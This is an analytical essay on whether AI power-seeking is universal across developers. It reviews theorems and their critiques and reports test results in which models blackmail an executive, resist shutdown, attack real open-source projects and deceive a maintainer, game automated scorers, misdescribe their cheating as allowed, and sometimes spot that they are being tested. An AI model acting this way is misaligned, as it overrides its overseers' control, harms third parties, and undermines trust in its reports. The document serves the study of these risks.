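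What the goal assigns value to also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts with five possible moves. If climbing down a ladder is the only move that saves the player's life, a goal that assigns a value to each move usually leads to the player's death, because at least four times as many arrangements of those values favor one of the other moves as favor climbing down. If the goal assigns values to later states of the game, most arrangements favor climbing down, because a living player can reach many more of those states. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect power-seeking only if the procedure is retargetable over final outcomes.

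For a trained system, the "procedure" is the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the reward cannot get it out. A better algorithm might stay in that room because the key there gives more reward than a sword several rooms away, and swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn many tasks.

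If these results are right, they give a reason to expect the tendency to seek power only in sufficiently capable systems, because a weak system can't reach the outcomes that require power. But a system can be useful without being very retargetable. A program that imitates human drivers has no reward function to rearrange, and it will mostly do what drivers do. A language model that accepts goals in plain English is highly retargetable for ordinary tasks, but its developers may have trained it to refuse certain requests. If that training works, asking the model for those outcomes won't bring them about.

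### How well this matches universality in physics

The theorems have much of what Batterman and Rice look for in an explanation. They prove that one feature matters and that certain details don't. Architecture doesn't appear in them, so a transformer and a recurrent network would show the same tendency if their training were equally retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the power-seeking tendency appears after a finite number of rounds of value iteration, before the method has found the exact optimum. Value iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy, starts from an arbitrary table of estimated values and updates it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the starting table's influence by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 no more than about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds. The starting table is therefore irrelevant in almost the physicist's sense. However, the reward function's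 influence doesn't fade, and each reward function leads to its own fixed point. The guarantee that the starting table's influence fades also doesn't carry over to the large neural networks that companies train.

A more important mismatch is that every sample of xenon has the same critical exponent, while the 75% in the example describes a collection of possible goals. An optimal agent with one particular goal either goes to the junction or shuts down. If every developer trained agents to value shutdown most whenever someone requested it, every actual agent would comply, and the theorem would still be true. Repeated averaging in the central limit theorem removes nearly all trace of the starting distribution, but nothing in the power-seeking theorems removes the effect of how developers choose goals. If developers choose goals that rank shutdown highest 90% of the time, the optimal agent goes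 to the junction 10% of the time.

The result also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If someone counts A, B and C as a single outcome, "still running", there is one outcome on each side and the 75% falls to 50%. Physicists, by contrast, get the same exponents whether they average over two-by-two or three-by-three blocks.

Thorstad exploits this with an imaginary place called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. With 100 such states against the three beyond the junction, the best one is in Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97%. If the counting argument predicted behavior, engineers could get AI systems to retire by adding enough harmless states. A sophisticated agent would probably see all these states as much the same, but if their number matters so little, the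 fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't reveal much about whether agents will avoid it.

A defender could answer that goals do distinguish between the outcomes that power makes possible. A delivery program's goal, for example, distinguishes between 100 and 1,000 parcels but not between two kinds of sheep. This is a good answer, but it relies on an assumption about what goals are like, and the counting argument was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption.

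### From optimal agents to trained ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected early on to studying optimal policies. The best possible policy for anything like the real world would require unlimited computation. A human who was optimal for reproduction would be born knowing an enormous amount, and studying such a person wouldn't help predict what real people do. Ngo also pointed out that the goals a network learns may be unlike the reward function that trained it, and that training might seldom produce an agent that plans towards outcomes.

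Alexander Turner, lead author on both papers, disagreed at the time. He argued that people can often rule out some behaviors without knowing which behavior is optimal. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's opening but can be confident that the champion won't allow checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals go better when the agent stays switched on, a highly capable agent can presumably see it too. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about the utility functions that an agent uses internally when it plans.

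The theorems would then apply to a trained network only if it contained something like a utility function and planned with it. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' single-letter answers are some evidence that the models have consistent preferences, but a good fit doesn't show that a model plans with those utilities.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming that training leaves it with some goal that fits the rewards it received. In the four-state example, suppose training has fixed the value of A at 6 and B at 3, but the agent has never encountered C or shutdown. If the values it assigns to those two are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, it prefers shutdown to the other three states with probability 32% and avoids it with probability 68%, which is lower than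 the earlier 75%. The probability would change again if the developers included shutdown in the training, so the training data would then be one of the details that matter.

Tarsney notes that all the reinforcement learning theorems of this kind, including Krakovna and Kramár's, assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time or has been trained to do so. That is a fairly specific kind of goal, so the theorems give only limited support to a claim about nearly all goals.

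An agent might also seek power without needing it for any goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) studies AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, along with a version that learns instead of searching through every possible future. The paper interprets one term in the learning version as a drive towards empowerment, which is roughly the range of distinguishable futures an agent can produce. The argument is purely theoretical and depends on that interpretation. But if a training method built in such a drive, the agent would go to the junction even when all four end states were worth the same to it, so the decision procedure would be relevant after all.

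### How far goals really converge

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that few instrumental goals are convergent. As Thorstad describes the argument, Gallow sets three constraints on what one may assume about an agent's desires. Under these constraints, a tendency to keep options open may be convergent, but seeking power in any worrying sense is not, unless one assumes more about the agent. Gallow adds that disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. He also warns that defining "power" as the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything makes the thesis trivially true.

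Tarsney offers a partial defense. He measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the van program can raise any one to a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. With a second depot, it could raise any one to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. If the program assigns the outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the depot increases its best expected utility from 0.70 to 0.85. If the utilities are 1, 0 and 0, the increase is from 0.6 to 0.8. Any expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes does better with the depot.

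The result holds for each goal separately, so it doesn't require counting goals. It also answers part of Gallow's complaint about triviality. Since the depot increases expected utility, the program will give something up or run some risk to get it, although how much risk it will accept depends on its goal. Tarsney argues that, with a little idealization, survival is usually a gain of this kind too. An agent that stays on could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been shut down, and it can usually also shift the odds towards the outcome it prefers.

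Most real gains in power are less complete. If the new options include all the old ones but don't improve on them in every direction, Tarsney proves only that an agent with an unknown goal is more likely than not to choose the new set. For example, information the agent can get without giving anything up never removes an option, since the agent can ignore what it learns, but it doesn't necessarily improve the agent's prospects for every goal.

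When a choice involves trade-offs, the goal matters again. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One situation lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that finds nine of the outcomes perfect and one terrible will choose the first situation to rule out the terrible one. An agent that values only one outcome will choose the second, since the first can give that outcome only an 11% chance. Tarsney uses examples of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which of two situations an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

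The exception is power that is close to absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty would do very well at nearly any goal, so both kinds of agent would want that power. Differences between goals therefore matter less as absolute power comes within reach, somewhat as differences between fluids matter less close to the critical point. But this depends on the world as well as the system. Where many strong competitors hold each other in check, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, and Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little.

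All these results assume that an agent judges its actions only by their outcomes. An agent could instead be averse to certain actions, such as taking over someone else's depot. Tarsney thinks that if nothing is known about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is about as likely as an attraction to it, so the weaker results might still hold. But developers know more than this about their agents, since they can try to train the aversion in.

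### Useful power and catastrophic power

Thorstad mainly objects that arguments about existential risk need a much stronger claim than the theorems could provide, namely that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Fewer still would try to take over the world, partly because they would fail, but also because the idea doesn't appeal to them.

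He thinks the shutdown result supports a different step of the argument. It could explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Their definition of power also fits an agent that wants to be in the best position to help people or save the whales.

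Tarsney helps show where the missing step might come from. Power doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it. A developer's ability to switch off an agent is a clear case, because the agent can secure its own operation only by taking that ability away. This connects avoiding shutdown to disempowerment, but only for one switch, and much more would have to happen before all of humanity lost control.

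Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals are evidence about actual ones. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street, where he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided being one only by luck. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three quarters of the arrangements favor a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent system with reasonable, if imperfect, training would be in a similar position.

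This criticism is the strongest because it applies to every result that relies on counting goals. Defenders can reply that people don't yet know how to train goals as reliably as Thorstad supposes, and that his own values came from evolution and upbringing, which an AI system hasn't been through. To support his view, Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors for use in experiments to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused with sensible reasons. But a model can explain what is wrong with a plan without being motivated to avoid similar plans when it acts, so this evidence is weak without tests of behavior.

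The criticism has less force against Tarsney's result about options that improve in every direction, because that result doesn't count goals. But it still assumes a maximizer with no aversion to the actions involved, the kind of aversion that stops Thorstad from robbing banks. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

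## Whether models from different developers seek power alike

Researchers test existing models directly because a theorem about possible goals can't establish how those models behave. They put models from several companies into the same situation and count how often each one blackmails someone, avoids shutdown or breaks into a system outside its task. If capable models form a universality class with respect to power-seeking, the counts should match across companies, or at least differ in some regular way.

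### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

"Agentic Misalignment", published by Anthropic in 2025, compared 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% and OpenAI's o3 in 9%, both in a version of the scenario that Anthropic had adapted for them.

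In an Anthropic experiment, models from five developers resorted to blackmail most of the time to avoid being replaced, which fits the definition of power-seeking. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the company's own summary, in which models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose harm when it was necessary to pursue their goals. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model in ordinary use would face such a situation, and at the time Anthropic knew of no case outside a test.

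Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested more directly whether models resist shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of simple problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes resisted, and the highest rate for any combination of model and prompt was 97%.

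The instructions may explain much of this. The model had to finish the problems and allow itself to be shut down, and the prompt didn't always make clear which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with an explicit statement that allowing shutdown did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of Palisade's 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the experiments are strong evidence of resistance when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

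A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its problems is still doing what instrumental convergence predicts. But if adding one sentence to the prompt prevents this, the behavior also depends on the prompt's wording, as it did for models from both Google and OpenAI.

### The incidents of 2026

In the 2026 cases, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered or attacked real outside systems. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) adds China's Moonshot AI to the developers that have reported agents misbehaving. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

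Most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. The tester asks a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and switches off the filters that would normally block hacking. These incidents show that the behavior isn't limited to one company's models, but not how often it happens.

Anthropic (2026) searched about 481 million transcripts for its own cases and found four incidents, involving seven runs in total. The incidents may be less rare than the total suggests, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access in a first scan and were selected for closer review. In all four incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

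The models didn't all respond alike. Claude Opus 4.7 noted that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded its target was real, although it usually kept going when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

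The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better figures on frequency because it ran one kind of challenge many times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

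| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms nine runs for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions and every run were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than the 2% figure implies.

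The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but OpenAI points out that it hadn't told them explicitly how they could use it. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI thinks this pushed models towards breaking the rules but doesn't explain every case, because some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed.

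### What the actions were for

Whether these incidents count as power-seeking depends partly on what the models were trying to achieve. The largest happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing many agents at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

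Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Early accounts had said instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test.

An agent can seek power for the sake of a score, though. Instrumental convergence is about the means agents use to reach their goals. These agents gained access to outside systems and control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could have served many other purposes. However, to get information for the other agents, some took risks that made them likely to fail their own tasks, and several ended their own runs. An agent protecting its own operation or score would have had good reason to avoid both.

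The number of participants is weak evidence about whether models from different developers converge, because the agents were copies of OpenAI models and read the same messages. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. But the 700 agents shared a few sets of weights and persuaded each other, so they are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

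Mythos 5's behavior in one of Anthropic's incidents looks more like the textbook case. It tried to obtain money to pay for a service it needed to continue, and gathering resources is one of the convergent goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. But when the attempt failed, Mythos 5 found a free alternative and went on with the task. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned one in any of the four incidents. AISI likewise concluded that the agents in its tests acted to complete their task.

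The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The comparison is good because a genie in a story grants the wish but ignores everything the person took for granted. It fits most of these cases better than an agent that gathers power for later use.

It is also difficult to treat them as evidence of power-seeking because the assignment itself was to gain access to computers. If a client hires a locksmith to open one door and he also opens the neighbor's, he has overstepped, but he was working on doors because of the job. A cleaner test would use a task unrelated to access or resources and see whether the model sought them anyway. The van program that takes over a second depot to deliver today's parcels would be an example.

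Models from different developers are most alike in how they game tests. AISI counted how often five models cheated in its hacking tests by using shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they often described their actions as allowed.

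### One test for eight models

AISI later built a simulation to find out how common the most serious behavior was. It gave a model a hacking task with a specified target and a summary of failed attempts, then recorded whether the model attacked unrelated software projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported the first results in September. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

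*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then compared eight models on 100 such scenarios and examined their written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
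| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The average is about 14% for the five Anthropic models and 13% for the three OpenAI models. These averages depend on which models AISI included, but the variation within each company is much larger than the difference between the two averages.

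Models with equal attack rates can also differ in why they don't attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected an attack to fail, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often. Capability differs widely between these models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

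Some models also seemed to detect that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently with a real target. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models' low rates of power seeking could mean that they behave better or that they are better at recognizing this kind of test.

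Results for the same models differ in other tests. In Anthropic's re-creation of an incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, far above the 1% or less that AISI found for those two. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Mythos 5 had the highest rate each time, so at least its ranking seems stable.

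For OpenAI's models, even the ranking depends on the test. In OpenAI's own alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorized target, 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. But AISI found Astra several times more likely than Sol to attack an unrelated project. AISI tested Astra before its release, so the two organizations may not have tested quite the same version. Still, these results differ from those in physics, where quite different methods give the same critical exponent.

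### A shared tendency at very different rates

Models from several companies tend to overstep when a task is hard and there is a way around the rules. Six of the eight models in AISI's simulation attempted an attack at least once, and all eight frequently looked into outside targets. In replays of the original incident, most models sometimes continued the attack even though, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked them directly, they said it would harm a real person. One company's mistake couldn't explain this behavior, which is some evidence for convergence, although shared training data and methods could also produce it.

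The rates are harder to reconcile with a universality class. The share of runs with an attempted attack fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In this test, the changes between those two releases had a larger effect than the differences between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The models don't respond to the same information either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when given extra clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 does respond to some evidence, since it stopped in replays of a different incident once Anthropic made it unmistakable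 that the internet was real. But the same details should affect the behavior of every member of a universality class, and that doesn't seem to be true of these two models.

Universality could still hold if the rates are like amplitudes, which can differ between developers as long as they change with capability in the same way. In OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. It also rose in Anthropic's models, from 8% in Opus 4.8 to 60% in Mythos 5, but then fell to 1% or less in the next three. Eight models are too few to establish a curve, but that drop rules out any simple rule that more capable models overstep more often in this test.

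Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. If that training also caused the drop in attacks, then the content of training can largely remove the behavior in a highly capable model. But the tendency to attack may still be there if the newer models merely recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because awareness of the test rose at the same time.

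## How to tell a universality class from a common origin

Models from different developers could behave alike only because they have a common origin. Developers train their leading models on much of the same human text, mostly use transformers, adopt each other's published methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. Similarity that arises this way is weak evidence of how a system built differently would behave. If capable systems form a universality class, a capable system with a new architecture and new data should still behave like the existing ones.

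*PhyloLM* (2024) observes that developers make most new language models from existing ones, and it borrows a method from genetics to draw their family trees. It treats the opening of a text as a gene and the word a model adds next as a variant of that gene. Models that often continue texts the same way are probably close relatives.

### Counting related models

Suppose a researcher measures the same quantity in m models. Each measurement has variance v, and any two have correlation r. The variance of the average adds up m terms of size v and m(m − 1) terms of size r × v, and divides the total by m²:

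variance of the average = v × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

With n independent models, it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be just as informative:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula this way for votes among several lines of reasoning. Anthropic's blackmail experiment compared 16 models. If their behavior had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as 16/13, or about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models could raise that number only to 1.25, because the formula never exceeds 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes the same ceiling for repeated ratings by one model. Two models with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 1.5 independent models, which is more than any number of models with a correlation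 of 0.8.

Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1889, when Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have got their customs from the same source. Biologists have the same problem with related species. All bats fly and nurse their young, but they inherited both traits from one ancestor, so a thousand species of bat count as a single case. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences between closely related species, because these arose after the species separated. For AI, this suggests comparing two models that share a parent and differ in one later step of training.

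Linguists can account for relatedness by splitting each language's features into a part shared by its whole family and a part specific to that language. When *Computational Typology* (2025) did this for two features of grammar, the estimated correlation between them within families was 0.50, but the plausible range ran from −0.67 to 0.98, so the data could barely show whether there was any correlation. A comparison of many models from a few developers may well be just as inconclusive.

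### How often models make the same mistakes

Scholars who reconstruct a manuscript's history rely on copying errors, because two scribes working independently will often both copy a word correctly but seldom make the same mistake. Similarly, shared mistakes are better evidence that AI models have a common origin than shared correct answers are.

Models share many of their wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to a multiple-choice exam in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A model's ancestry may therefore not be visible from the outside. *Do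 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement on wrong answers, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective sample size to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Panels of people counted as roughly 4 to 6, which suggests that the difficulty of the questions explains only part of the correlation. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, those three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters.

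Some estimates exaggerate the dependence between models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. But the estimate is based on how often the models voted alike, and independent models also vote alike when they are all correct.

Models from different companies also make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even after allowing for developer and architecture. This looks like models converging as they become more capable, but more accurate models may also have more training data in common,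 or their few remaining mistakes may fall on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, controlled for wrong answers that attract many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same mistake. Pairs still failed together more often than this estimate predicted. Tieman and Markou also measured how much each pair's answers to open-ended prompts shared patterns, using the space a program saved by compressing the answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. A common origin would produce this link between writing habits and mistakes on unrelated tests, but the result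 doesn't identify the origin.

These correlations concern wrong answers, and the correlation for power-seeking could be higher or lower. They also don't distinguish between the two explanations, because members of a universality class would behave alike too. They do show that testing another model of the usual kind adds very little evidence.

### Where the predictions differ

If capable systems form a universality class and greater capability brings them closer to its shared behavior, the differences between them should shrink as capability rises. The behavior should also persist when only the architecture, the data or the objective changes, which is the stability that Batterman takes universality to imply. Where it doesn't persist, researchers should be able to predict which systems fall outside the class from a few variables named in advance, as they can for magnets from dimension and symmetry.

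If the similarity comes from a common origin, it should depend on shared data and lineage. Two models trained on the same text should behave alike even when neither is very capable, and training one of them on different text should make their behavior diverge however capable they are. Capability would matter only where more capable models happen to share more data or lineage.

Suppose two weak van programs learned from different companies' records, and one takes vans it doesn't need in 40% of runs and the other in 10%. If the programs belong to one universality class, stronger versions might do so in 30% and 27% of runs. If similar behavior instead depends on a common origin, the stronger versions might do so in 60% and 15% of runs, and the rates would converge only after retraining both on the same records.

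Both explanations predict that two architectures trained on the same text will behave alike, so researchers cannot distinguish them with the comparison they make most often. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV) on identical text, with six random seeds each. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the probabilities the models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. Three simple quantities, including word frequency, explained up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities. The models were small, and much of their agreement evidently came from the text.

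### A crossed experiment

To separate the explanations, researchers need to vary architecture, data and objective independently and train every combination. A small invented example shows the arithmetic. The table gives the share of runs in which a van program takes vans it doesn't need:

| Invented rates | Records from company A | Records from company B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60% | 20% |
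| Mamba | 56% | 16% |

The overall average is 38%. The two architectures average 40% and 36%, each 2 points from the overall average, which gives a variance of 2² = 4. The two sets of records average 58% and 18%, each 20 points away, which gives a variance of 20² = 400. The total variance is 404, and the data account for 99% of it.

A full experiment might use three architectures, three data sets, three objectives and four levels of capability, with three random seeds for each combination. The objectives could be predicting the data, earning a reward for each action, and earning a reward only for the result of a long task. Researchers would match the systems at each level of capability on tasks that give no opportunity to seek power. The next table shows invented variances, in squared percentage points, at the lowest and highest levels.

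| Source of variance | One class | Classes set by the objective | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 100 → 4 | 100 → 4 | 16 → 16 |
| Data | 225 → 9 | 225 → 9 | 400 → 400 |
| Objective | 144 → 6 | 144 → 400 | 36 → 36 |
| Combinations of these | 64 → 4 | 64 → 9 | 49 → 49 |
| Random seed | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 |
| Total | 542 → 32 | 542 → 431 | 510 → 510 |

If there is one class, nearly every effect except the seed's disappears. If the objective separates several classes, its effect grows, like that of a relevant detail in physics, while the others shrink. If the systems share a common origin, the effect of the data stays large. Percentages alone could hide this difference. In the "one class" column, the share of variance due to data falls only from 42% to 28%, although the variance itself falls from 225 to 9.

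The row for combinations matters because the effect of architecture can depend on the data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) searched for the best architecture for each of several tasks. Architecture mattered a lot on algorithmic tasks but very little on ordinary text and code. Someone who compared architectures only on web text could wrongly conclude that architecture never matters. Similarly, if all three data sets consist of human web text, the variance due to data could be small even though the similarity has a common origin, so at least one data set should contain no human text.

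Such an experiment would be expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training run of a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip that developers use for training. At that size, the 324 runs in the design above would take about 6.5 million H100 hours. Models that small also don't count as capable, so runs at the highest level would cost far more.

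### Experiments that cover part of it

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing power-seeking. They kept the architecture fixed and changed what the training text said about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, the worse of which would help with many different goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the worse action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On questions without matching stories, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after later training in following instructions.

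So data can matter a great deal for this behavior. But the models were all the same size and only answered multiple-choice questions. A defender of universality could argue that the data would matter less in more capable models, and testing that would require an experiment at several levels of capability.

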